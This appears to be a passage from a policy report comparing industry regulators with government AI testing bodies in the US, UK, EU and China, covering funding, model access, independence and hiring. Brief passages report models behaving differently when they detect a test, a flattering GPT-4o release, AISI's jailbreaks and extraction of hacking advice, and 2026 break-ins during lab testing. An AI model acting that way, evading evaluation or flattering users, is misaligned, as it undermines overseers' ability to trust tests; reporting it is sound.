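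By the late 1980s patients, especially those with AIDS, were demanding faster decisions, and the FDA lacked the staff to make them. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency charge companies for reviews, and in return the agency agreed to deadlines. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. By 2008 the FDA was promising to decide on 90% of new drugs within 10 months, or six months for priority drugs.

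Companies' fees now pay for most of the FDA's work on human drugs. The Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026) puts them at $1,813 million of a $2,498 million budget for 2026, or 73%. Since 2021 the fees have risen by 39%, while Congress's funding for this work has fallen slightly.

A company pays its application fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, so the fee doesn't reward approval. The industry's influence comes from the negotiations every five years over what the fees will pay for. The current law expires in September 2027. If Congress did not renew it, the FDA would lose the power to collect fees, as the biotechnology industry's lobby group notes (BIO, 2026). In April 2026, seven FDA officials answered questions about the agency's finances from six representatives of drug companies and their lobby groups, according to the published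 minutes (FDA, 2026). *PDUFA VIII* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the industry had asked earlier in the talks why the FDA's payroll spending rose in a year when the agency cut staff.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, compared drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before its review deadlines with drugs it had approved at other times. The first group later had more serious safety problems. FDA staff could not reproduce the numbers and found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted missing four or five of the FDA's severe "black box" warnings, but said that the agency's records had omitted some too.

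KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected results for 1993 to 2005. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15% later received a black box warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%, so the correction cut the ratio from nearly five to three. The corrected percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few more disputed warnings would change the result noticeably.

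The two sides disagreed on which drugs the FDA had approved near a deadline. In Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, an FDA official says that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before their deadlines. In Carpenter's data, the share was 28%. Reviewers may also need until the deadline to finish the hardest applications, so the drugs' own risks could explain part of the difference between them and drugs approved at other times. The study gives good reason to suspect that deadlines lead to some hasty approvals, but it is weak evidence of how many.

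Even if the deadlines caused all these problems, they might have saved lives overall. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster access to drugs under the fee system saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs took away no more than 56,000. A good deadline system would keep most of this gain while letting reviewers pause the deadline when they find a problem. The terms proposed for 2028 to 2032 would go a little way towards this by letting the FDA extend a deadline once, by three months, while a company deals with faults that inspectors found at its factory (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter*, 2026).

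### Offshore oil

The US Minerals Management Service (MMS) leased drilling areas to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year in royalties and other payments for the government, and enforced safety rules on the same companies. On 20 April 2010 gas and oil burst from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven workers died, and the well leaked for 87 days.

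The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill reported in *Deep Water* (2011) that revenue from offshore drilling had distorted the priorities of the US regulator, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), for decades. Politicians of both parties wanted the money, and strict safety rules might have slowed drilling. The MMS had considered requiring companies to adopt formal safety management plans since 1991, but the companies preferred a voluntary scheme, and there was no binding rule until after the disaster.

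The MMS was also short of skilled staff. In the Gulf, about 55 inspectors covered roughly 3,000 facilities. A government review after the spill found that nearly half of the inspectors surveyed thought their training was inadequate. Drilling had moved into much deeper water, and the agency had not kept up. It took many of its technical standards from the American Petroleum Institute, which also lobbies for the industry.

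Before leaving a well, a crew can lower the pressure inside it to see whether oil and gas leak in. At Macondo, this test was the last chance to prevent the blowout, but the crew misread the result. The US offshore regulator, the Minerals Management Service, did not require the test or explain how to interpret it, so an inspector checking compliance with its rules would have found no violation.

After the spill, the government gave leasing, safety and revenue collection to separate bodies. Britain had moved offshore safety out of its energy department nearly two decades earlier, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The National Commission found that between 2004 and 2009 offshore workers in American waters were more than four times as likely to die, per hour worked, as those in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. Countries count accidents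 differently and other conditions vary, but a gap that large suggests that differences between the regulators explain part of it.

Conflicting duties made regulation worse at the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which oversaw US offshore drilling, and at NISA, Japan's nuclear regulator. But separating those duties did not prevent the failures at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant or on the Boeing 737 MAX. A regulator's source of funding predicts its success even less well. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all its costs from the companies it regulates, while the MMS got most of its money from Congress. Industry funding is more dangerous when companies can negotiate how the regulator works, as they do at the FDA.

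### The same banks under two supervisors

Case histories cannot show exactly how much each weakness mattered, because the worst agencies usually had several at once. American banking allows a cleaner comparison. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues studied state-chartered banks, which state and federal supervisors take turns examining, usually every 12 or 18 months. The timetable is fixed in advance, so a bank can't choose an easier examiner when it gets into trouble. Both supervisors use the same rating scale, from 1 (soundest) to 5 (weakest).

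Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who then reversed some of the federal downgrades at the next visit. Banks reported more bad loans and held more capital under federal supervisors. Since the bank and the rules were the same, the supervisor must have made the difference.

Leniency did harm in banking. In states where local supervisors were more lenient than federal ones, more banks failed and fewer repaid their emergency government aid. But strictness is not always right, as Peltzman's work on drugs shows.

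Agarwal and colleagues also looked for the cause. State supervisors seemed to give more weight to the local economy, which would suffer if a bank stopped lending, and to some extent they had fewer resources, so both incentives and competence contributed. The researchers found no evidence that state examiners were lenient in the hope of jobs at the banks, which suggests that a lenient regulator isn't necessarily corrupt.

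### How well the comparison fits AI

AI has no equivalent of the FAA's numerical standards. An aircraft engineer knows roughly how rare a "major" failure must be, but a lab that rates a model "High" for cyber capability is making a judgement that isn't tied to any agreed probability. Even a regulator with excellent staff would therefore have trouble deciding what a lab must prove. However, assumptions need checking even when there are standards. Boeing had a detailed standard and still assumed that pilots would react quickly, much as Anthropic assumed that its test environments were sealed.

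AI also has a much shorter accident record. Agarwal and colleagues could judge lenient supervisors by the number of banks that later failed, and American air crash investigators learn from each crash because they work independently of the manufacturer. The 2026 break-ins gave AI labs some accidents to learn from, but the labs wrote the most detailed accounts. Aviation has often built regulation around the lessons of accidents, but if the first major AI disaster is severe enough, it may be too late to do the same.

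The pace of AI development would make the FDA's methods hard to copy. Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos in April 2026 and was assessing Mythos 5.2 by November. A ten-month review of the first model, the standard length for a drug, would still have been running. A regulator could move faster by hiring more people. It could also approve a lab's testing methods in advance and check how the lab applies them, but it would then depend more on the lab's honesty.

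Fast development also makes late changes more common, and MCAS shows how dangerous these can be. Boeing made the software stronger after its first hazard assessment, and the revised documents did not clearly show what had changed. The dispute over Google's Deep Think was similarly about whether safety tests of one version of a model still applied to an improved one. Requiring developers to report every major change made after testing would address this, but the regulator would need staff who could understand the reports.

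AI is easier to test in some ways. Regulators can't melt down a reactor to test it, but they can run a copy of an AI model thousands of times. However, the model may behave differently when it detects a test. Regulators of car emissions faced a similar problem with Volkswagen, whose engine software recognised laboratory tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. Volkswagen admitted the deception in 2015 after American regulators threatened to withhold approval of its new cars.

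Peltzman's argument also applies to AI, since a delayed model might have helped doctors or scientists. The argument is strongest for harms that appear gradually and that a lab can reverse, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. It is much weaker if a model's weights are public, because nobody can recall them, or if a single failure could kill very many people.

Labs might also try to copy the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which American utilities inspect one another's plants. A disaster at one lab could bring severe restrictions on all of them, and the same fear was the utilities' main reason for inspecting one another. But most utilities had local monopolies when they founded INPO, so they lost little by letting other utilities' engineers see their plants. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely.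 INPO could also rely on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to shut a plant that ignored its advice. Inspectors from rival labs would have much less influence without a regulator able to stop a release.

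## How capable and how independent are governments' AI oversight bodies?

Britain has one of the world's strongest public teams for testing frontier models, but no law lets it require a lab to hand over a model. The European Union can demand access and impose fines, but it has far fewer people working on safety. The United States, where most frontier labs have their headquarters, gives its civilian testing centre $10 million a year and has handed much of the work to security agencies and the White House. China can stop a company from launching a chatbot, and uses that power partly to censor political speech.

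The table compares the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, called CAISI until 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the European Commission's AI Office and the Cyberspace Administration of China.

| | Staff and money | Access to models | Power over companies | Political position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CAISSI** (November 2026) | $10 million a year, no permanent director | Voluntary | None | Commerce Department unit whose officials also report informally to the White House |
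| **AISI** (November 2026) | 100+ technical staff, £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October | Voluntary, often before release | None | Part of a ministry, with close ties to the prime minister |
| **EU AI Office** (August 2026) | 140+ staff, 40+ of them in the safety unit | Can demand it | Fines, and demands to restrict or withdraw a model | Part of the European Commission |
| **Cyberspace Administration of China** (since August 2023) | Large agency with many other duties | Companies must register public chatbots before launch | Can refuse registration | Answers to the Communist Party leadership |

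### The American testing centre

CAISSI's budget is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from 8 November. The government hired a director for the centre in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of its parent institute has also been the centre's acting director.

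The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers crash new cars into walls and publish the data. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

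An executive order and a national security memorandum, both issued in 2026, gave most of the new work on AI security to agencies other than CAISI. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in government, describes how the work is divided. The National Security Agency (NSA), the military's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". It uses a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, which it is developing with the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Treasury also helps to run the voluntary testing framework and leads a clearinghouse that coordinates fixes for software flaws. The order requires these agencies only to consult CAISI's parent institute.

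Some of this improves the government's competence, because the NSA has many of the government's best cyber experts. The other two agencies are weaker. The Treasury had done little on AI policy before 2026, and CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director. Skill in hacking is also little evidence of skill in biology. Much of the government's expertise on biological and nuclear weapons is in the Energy Department's national laboratories, but the executive order gives that department no task.

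The arrangement is formally voluntary, but officials have used more power than that suggests. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story, reported in July that officials had started to decide which companies and organisations could use new frontier models, a choice labs had previously made themselves. It also reported that officials had asked OpenAI to restrict its GPT-5.6 model. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. Horizon reports that the Commerce Department used export controls to limit foreign access to one model.

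Officials can use informal power quickly and without an act of Congress, but it leaves little for anyone to check. If officials ask a lab to hold back a model without publishing their reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether the officials found a danger, wanted the model for themselves or preferred some customers to others.

### Closeness to the president

In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites the news website The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said the change was needed because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press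 that the White House had asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to one of its offices.

Some observers make a serious case that this could bring the centre influence and perhaps more money. As a unit of the Commerce Department, the centre got $10 million and a minor role in the executive order. A warning about a model is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it, and in 2026 those people were in the White House.

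Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise the centre's decisions, or alter or mute its findings in deference to the technology industry. Staff who saw a director lose his job within days have good reason to avoid unwelcome findings, and if they cannot publish, nobody outside the government will know what they left out.

British experience suggests that closeness to the head of government is not the main danger for an oversight body. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, has also advised the prime minister on AI, and AISI lists the backing of the prime minister's office among its strengths. Yet it has kept publishing research under three prime ministers from two parties, and its budget has grown. CAISSI would be safer in the White House if it could publish its results and if its director had a fixed term, although fixed terms are not always secure, as President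 Trump's dismissal of a nuclear commissioner in 2025 showed. AISI has no such protection either, and depends on each prime minister choosing not to interfere.

### What AISI can do

The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to publicly funded computing worth over £1.5 billion. Its leaders include former heads of teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). It worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological weapons safeguards and found dozens of weaknesses, including new "universal jailbreaks", methods of getting a model to answer almost any forbidden question.

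AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In one case, its staff needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. AISI reports its findings to the company, which then tries to fix the problem. These results are better evidence of AISI's competence than the size of its staff, because the weaknesses remained after the labs' own checks.

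AISI also works fast. It published its findings on Claude Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, and it was the only government body outside the United States with access at the time. In one of its tests, models attempt a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI completed it much faster.

AISI sees less of how labs build their models. The New York Times reports that its researchers receive no information about how labs train and create top models, but AISI claims "privileged access to their development approaches". Some labs may share some details with some of its staff, but either way the labs decide what to share. The break-ins of 2026 happened while companies were testing their own models, so a government team that examines a model shortly before release would have had little chance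 of noticing them.

AISI cannot make a lab repair a fault or delay a launch. It also keeps much of its research private, sharing it only with certain government agencies and companies. AISI has good reasons not to publish methods for getting round safeguards, but the public then has to trust its account of how serious a fault was.

Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the government promised AISI another £120 million in October 2026. If spread over three years, for example, the money would raise AISI's £66 million annual budget by about 60%. Labs spend far more. Anthropic's contracts require it to pay $70.7 billion in the year after September 2026, which is about 800 times AISI's budget and 7,000 times CAISI's $10 million. Testing a model doesn't need to cost as much as building one, but if labs release models more often, a team of fixed size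 has less time to test each.

### Seventeen days without new models

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from Cairncross's Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed it the next day. Trump had met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations two days before Politico's story.

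A senior American official said the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before labs shared the models with partners. The official also gave a simpler reason: "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI, announcing that it was available only to certain American organisations. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

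The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed the request, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts 17 days without access. That is the time between the two newspaper reports, so the interruption was probably longer.

The security argument has some force. If a model can find flaws in the software that runs hospitals and banks, a government will want time to repair its own systems before anyone else examines the model. But AISI had handled Mythos in April without any known leak, and Britain is one of the United States' closest intelligence allies. The request also made one of the most experienced public testers of frontier models wait for an American system whose civilian centre had lost two directors that year. A fault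 that AISI would have caught might have reached the public before AISI could test for it.

Anthropic apparently complied with a request that Politico did not describe as a legal order. After its dispute with the Pentagon, it had much more to lose by refusing than by disappointing AISI. This fits Hardin's idea of encapsulated interest well, since Anthropic protected the relationship that mattered more to it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer assume it will have access and should develop other work, such as helping private firms that test AI. They also note that changing AISI's dependence on the labs' goodwill would take legislation.

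Parliament could pass a law making testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a lab might then launch there later, or not at all. American labs would also still be subject to American export controls.

### The directors' letter

In a letter dated 29 November, AISI's directors warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day. In its central passage, the directors warned that unless something changes, AI may improve too quickly for people to oversee and control it, though they called themselves "highly uncertain" about this (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

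The letter also states that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). The directors added that no reliable evidence shows that current techniques can make more capable systems safe. If they are right, giving AISI legal powers and a larger budget would not let it certify such a system as safe. It could still find faults and tell ministers when a lab claimed more than the evidence supported.

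AISI has to rely on the labs for much of the evidence on AI's role in their research. Faisal cites Anthropic's estimate that AI led 26% of its research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. METR had access to Anthropic's internal evidence and still found much of it hard to interpret. A government team without that access would find it harder to tell a real acceleration from a change in how a company measures it.

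A testing body gains money and status when a prime minister worries about AI, and AISI had received its £120 million only a month before. But the repeated admissions of uncertainty make exaggeration less likely, and staff at the labs had expressed similar fears in July.

The letter is weaker evidence that AISI is politically independent, because it supported Burnham, who had promised in September to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency. AISI would give stronger evidence of its independence by publishing a finding that embarrassed the government, such as a serious fault in a model that ministers had just bought for the health service.

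Burnham responded with four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. He also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. Because this was only a request, AISI still depends on the labs' consent, as it did in September.

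### The European Union

The EU took the opposite approach and passed a law first. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. After the news about Mythos, a Polish member of the European Parliament asked Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. According to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, she replied in writing that the office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, and that most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. She added that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory from August.

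Forty people at the office have to cover every general-purpose model on the European market, including Chinese ones, and do legal work that AISI doesn't have to do. The office has also struggled to hire specialists, because it generally recruits only EU citizens and pays far less than a lab. It is strong in cybersecurity, but that doesn't show how well it could judge a biological risk. AISI published its results on Mythos within a week, although it had no legal right to see the model. Anthropic has since offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to the model.

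The AI Office can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover (about 11 days' sales) or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the example of the lab that wants to skip a three-week test, managers might prefer to risk the fine if they expected the delay to cost more, especially if they thought 40 people were unlikely to notice. The office can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The maximum fine for refusing is the same, but few businesses would keep buying a model that the Commission had declared unlawful.

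The AI Office has had these powers for only four months. Its first demand for access to a model that a lab would prefer to keep private will test whether its staff know what to look for and whether the Commission is willing to confront an American company. Trade disputes with the United States give the Commission a reason to avoid such a confrontation.

### China

China has both a research network and a regulator. The New York Times lists it among the countries that have formed institutes similar to AISI. China's institute, the China AI Safety and Development Association, links existing universities and research centres and is not a regulator. The regulator is the Cyberspace Administration. Since August 2023, companies have had to assess the security of any generative AI service that could influence public opinion, and register it with the agency, before offering it to the Chinese public.

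A 2024 technical standard describes the assessment. The company must write at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The company must also write at least 500 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. The second requirement prevents companies from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything. Officials also run their own tests. In 2024 an employee of one Chinese company told the Financial Times that a team from the agency had come to the company's offices to question its model, and that the model failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear.

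The Chinese system shows that a government can require checks before launch without stopping its industry. Hundreds of services have registered, and Chinese companies make the best open-weight models in the world. But the standard's list of 31 risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overturn the political system. Official guidance has also covered biological weapons and loss of control since 2024, but it is less binding than registration. A chatbot that criticises the party leadership is therefore more likely to be kept off the market than one that gives a biologist slightly more help than is safe. The regulator has power and is competent at what it chooses to do, but its incentives lead it to protect the government first.

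### Growth, weapons and rivalry

Democratic governments also want things from AI that can conflict with safety. Britain's new cabinet committee is meant both to exploit AI's opportunities and to manage it safely. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) combines help for British AI companies with protection from threats. Japan's nuclear regulator and the American offshore oil regulator show how badly oversight can fail when one body must both promote an industry and keep it safe. AISI does not have to promote the AI industry, which is an advantage, but the ministers who set its budget do.

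British ministers argued in October that the economy would benefit from AI only if infrastructure and businesses could withstand AI-enabled attacks. This gives them a motive to pay for cyber defence, but much less reason to support a rule that would delay a profitable model because of a small risk of catastrophe.

Governments also depend on the labs for resources. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab has up to £300 million in public money and company commitments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million of that in resources, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). The Biosecurity Lab will defend against biological threats and will not regulate the two companies, but a minister considering strict rules for them would know that they could withdraw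 up to two-thirds of its support. American nuclear operators cannot withdraw funding from their regulator in this way, because the law requires them to pay its fees.

Military use creates a sharper conflict of interest. Under the 2026 memorandum, the US Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, must buy frontier models faster and review its rules on autonomous weapons. The NSA is part of that department, so it helps judge how dangerous a model is while the department is trying to acquire it. A model that finds unknown software flaws is also useful to the NSA, which exploits such flaws to spy. The NSA once kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years to serve its own mission, and other people suffered much of the resulting harm. Somebody stole the tool the NSA used to exploit the flaw, and in 2017 criminals used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

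Rivalry with China affects how the White House defines success. In October Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar to coordinate efforts to maintain American leadership. Countries in a race face the same problem as the two labs competing for one prize. Rivalry can improve one type of safety, since a government that fears Chinese spies will want labs to protect their models from theft. Under the memorandum, the NSA must help companies do this, for example by vetting staff and hardening data centres. Rivalry gives officials no similar reason to ask labs to release models more slowly.

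### Industry influence

The best-known study of capture in AI policy is a 2024 paper by Kevin Wei and colleagues, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*. They interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence American policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions policymakers consider. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten influence over academic research, and nine control of information. The experts mainly feared that regulation would be absent, weak or skewed towards some goals over others.

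These interviews show what informed people suspected in 2024, but they don't show that companies changed any particular rule, which is the evidence Carpenter and Moss ask for. Since then, the ways companies could influence policy have become easier to document.

Horizon reports that the investor Marc Andreessen and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, sit on President Trump's council of science and technology advisers and have influenced policy. The council's co-chair, David Sacks, reportedly intervened to delay an earlier version of the executive order on AI security. Trump has since asked the council for a report on the risks of AI. In Europe, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained in 2025 that model developers had separate workshops with the experts drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, while most other participants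 had fewer chances to speak. Officials could reasonably want to hear from developers, who know most about what a rule would require of them, but the groups objected to the unequal access.

AI companies can also gain influence over government through staff who move between the two. In September, Chi Onwurah, the chair of a House of Commons committee, wrote to the government about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Clifford had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what would stop him from sharing commercially valuable information. By contrast, AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after joining AISI, when the company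 was worth a tiny fraction of its present value. Giving up those potential gains suggests that he did not want the job only for its status.

Companies and investors also spend heavily on American elections. Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the main backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started in 2025 with more than $100 million and opposes state AI rules it considers excessive. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a bill on frontier AI safety. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The two sides partly cancel out, though people who might be harmed by a future accident have no comparable fund. Politicians learn from both sides that a vote on AI can draw millions of dollars in support or opposition.

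CAISSI's dismissed director, small budget and unpublished reports seem to result more from a struggle inside the administration than from regulatory capture. OpenAI publicly asked policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support, and argued for a civilian evaluator instead of the NSA. It may have expected a civilian body to be friendlier, or hoped that a federal tester would weaken the case for state laws, but a company that wanted a weak regulator would be unlikely to lobby for a bigger one.

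Burnham told MPs that his intervention had come partly from conversations with the leading labs, and one of his principles would concentrate powerful models in the hands of "good actors". Such a rule could protect the public from criminals, but it would also benefit companies that control who uses their models and burden rivals that publish theirs for anyone to download. That benefit doesn't prove regulatory capture, and AISI's advice gave Burnham an independent reason to act.

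Voters and accidents can also push governments toward stricter AI rules. Trump had repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety requirements, but on 9 October, after a summer of break-ins and weeks before the midterm elections, his AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

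## How can regulators recruit, pay and keep technical staff?

Governments that want to check frontier models have to compete for staff with the labs, which pay several times as much. Most technical offers from the AI Security Institute fall between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its job advertisement, *Expression of Interest*. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump, gives two ceilings for federal pay in 2025, one for ordinary posts and one for the most senior. Technical staff at top AI companies can easily earn seven figures, according to Transformer's autumn 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

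| | Annual pay for technical staff |
|---|---|
| **EU AI Office** | $55,000–$120,000, lightly taxed |
| **AISI** | £65,000–£145,000 (about $88,000–$196,000) |
| **US federal ceilings** | $195,200 for ordinary posts, $250,600 for the most senior |
| **Leading AI companies** | Over $500,000 for the median software engineer, and often over $1 million for sought-after specialists |

The company figures predate Anthropic's stock market listing and may now be too low.

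At the exchange rate Transformer used, AISI's top specialist salary almost exactly equals the American ceiling for ordinary posts. Yet AISI has built a technical team of more than 100, while CAISI lost two directors in 2026. Pay scales therefore explain little of the difference between them. Funding for posts, hiring speed and working conditions probably explain more.

### Money or pay rules

A hundred specialists on £145,000 each would cost AISI £14.5 million a year in salaries, or 22% of its £66 million budget. At lab-level pay, which is five times as much and close to a seven-figure package in dollars, they would cost £72.5 million. That exceeds the whole budget, which also has to cover computing. Spread over three years, the £120 million that ministers promised in October would raise the budget to £106 million a year, but lab-level salaries for the hundred specialists would still take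 68% of it.

AISI could afford to match the labs' pay for a few specialists. Raising ten of them from £145,000 to £725,000 would cost £5.8 million, about 9% of its budget. The obstacles are the pay rules and the politics of paying an official roughly four times as much as the prime minister.

CAISI's first problem is its budget. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that a specialist paid $195,200 a year costs the government about $350,000 with overheads. CAISI's $10 million a year would pay for 28 such people and leave nothing for computing, so raising the pay ceiling without raising the budget would shrink the team. The institute thinks CAISI needs $26 million a year to do a minimal version of its work and $84 million to do everything assigned to it in the administration's AI Action Plan. The president requested $27 million for 2027.

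In Brussels the pay scale is a bigger problem than the budget. Doubling the pay of the 40 people in the AI Office's safety unit would cost only $4.8 million a year, even if they all earned the top advertised salary of $120,000. But András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that rigid pay scales leave little room to attract people from the private sector.

### Allowances and quicker hiring

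AISI pays more than the civil service pay scale allows by adding a "technical allowance" to basic salary. At the highest level, a specialist receives £74,605 in basic salary and £70,395 in allowance. An allowance is one of the fastest remedies because an agency with permission to pay one can include it in its next job offer. It can also cause resentment, since a colleague on the same basic salary without the allowance earns about half as much.

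Managers can still earn more than technical experts. A Cabinet Office post promoting the use of AI across departments pays up to £18,000 more than AISI's top specialist level (Dunton, 2026, *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director*). An expert who wants a pay rise may have to stop doing technical work.

American agencies can add bonuses of up to 25% of salary, or 50% with the approval of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages federal hiring. On a salary of $195,200, a 50% bonus would be $97,600, but the $250,600 ceiling on total pay limits it to $55,400. OPM can lift that ceiling for posts it considers critical, and the America First Policy Institute wants it to do so for some AI roles.

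Slow hiring can lose candidates who would have accepted the salary. In 2024 AISI told the Civil Service Commission, which enforces fair recruitment in Britain, that the researchers it wanted were used to starting a job within a week of applying. Civil service jobs normally require open competition, but the Commission can make exceptions. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the exceptions it made for AISI, called "Class Approvals". These let AISI hire a small number of people for agreed types of role, using an agreed selection method that had to include technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitored the results, raised the number of hires allowed as it gained confidence in AISI's process, and has since offered the arrangement to other organisations.

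Open competition exists to stop officials from hiring their friends, so exceptions risk favouritism. The Civil Service Commission publishes the more senior exceptions, which lets outsiders check for it. Appointments made this way can also be short. AISI's head of testing was on a 24-month temporary appointment, according to the Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025). A team with many such contracts has to persuade people to stay, or replace them, every two years.

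The United States already has a similar exemption, direct-hire authority, which covers technical AI roles until 2028. The America First Policy Institute thinks it makes it easier to choose candidates but does little to attract them. The EU has been slower than either country. Its hiring takes several months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that some applicants had taken other jobs while they waited. The AI Office is also under pressure to balance 27 nationalities among its staff.

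### Staff on loan

In a secondment, an expert works for the government temporarily and then returns to her employer. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, American agencies can borrow people from universities and nonprofit bodies and split their salaries with the lender. The act doesn't cover companies, where most expertise in frontier AI is. The Pentagon has a separate exchange for company staff, which the America First Policy Institute would like to extend to other agencies. A loan can fill a gap without creating a permanent post, but the expert leaves just as she has learned how the agency works. The Institute for Progress thinks such loans wouldn't be enough to staff even a minimal CAISSI.

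Fellowships recruit people in groups for a fixed term. One class of Presidential Innovation Fellows put 17 technologists into ten agencies for a year, according to the GSA, the federal agency that runs the scheme. An average of fewer than two per agency may be enough to improve a website but not to staff a testing laboratory. Larger schemes can end when the administration changes. The US Digital Corps, which was meant to lead young technologists into permanent jobs, had 70 fellows in its 2024 class and had taken no new class under President Trump by May 2026. LawAI's *US Tech Force* compares it with the Biden administration's AI Talent Surge, which hired about 250 people in a year.

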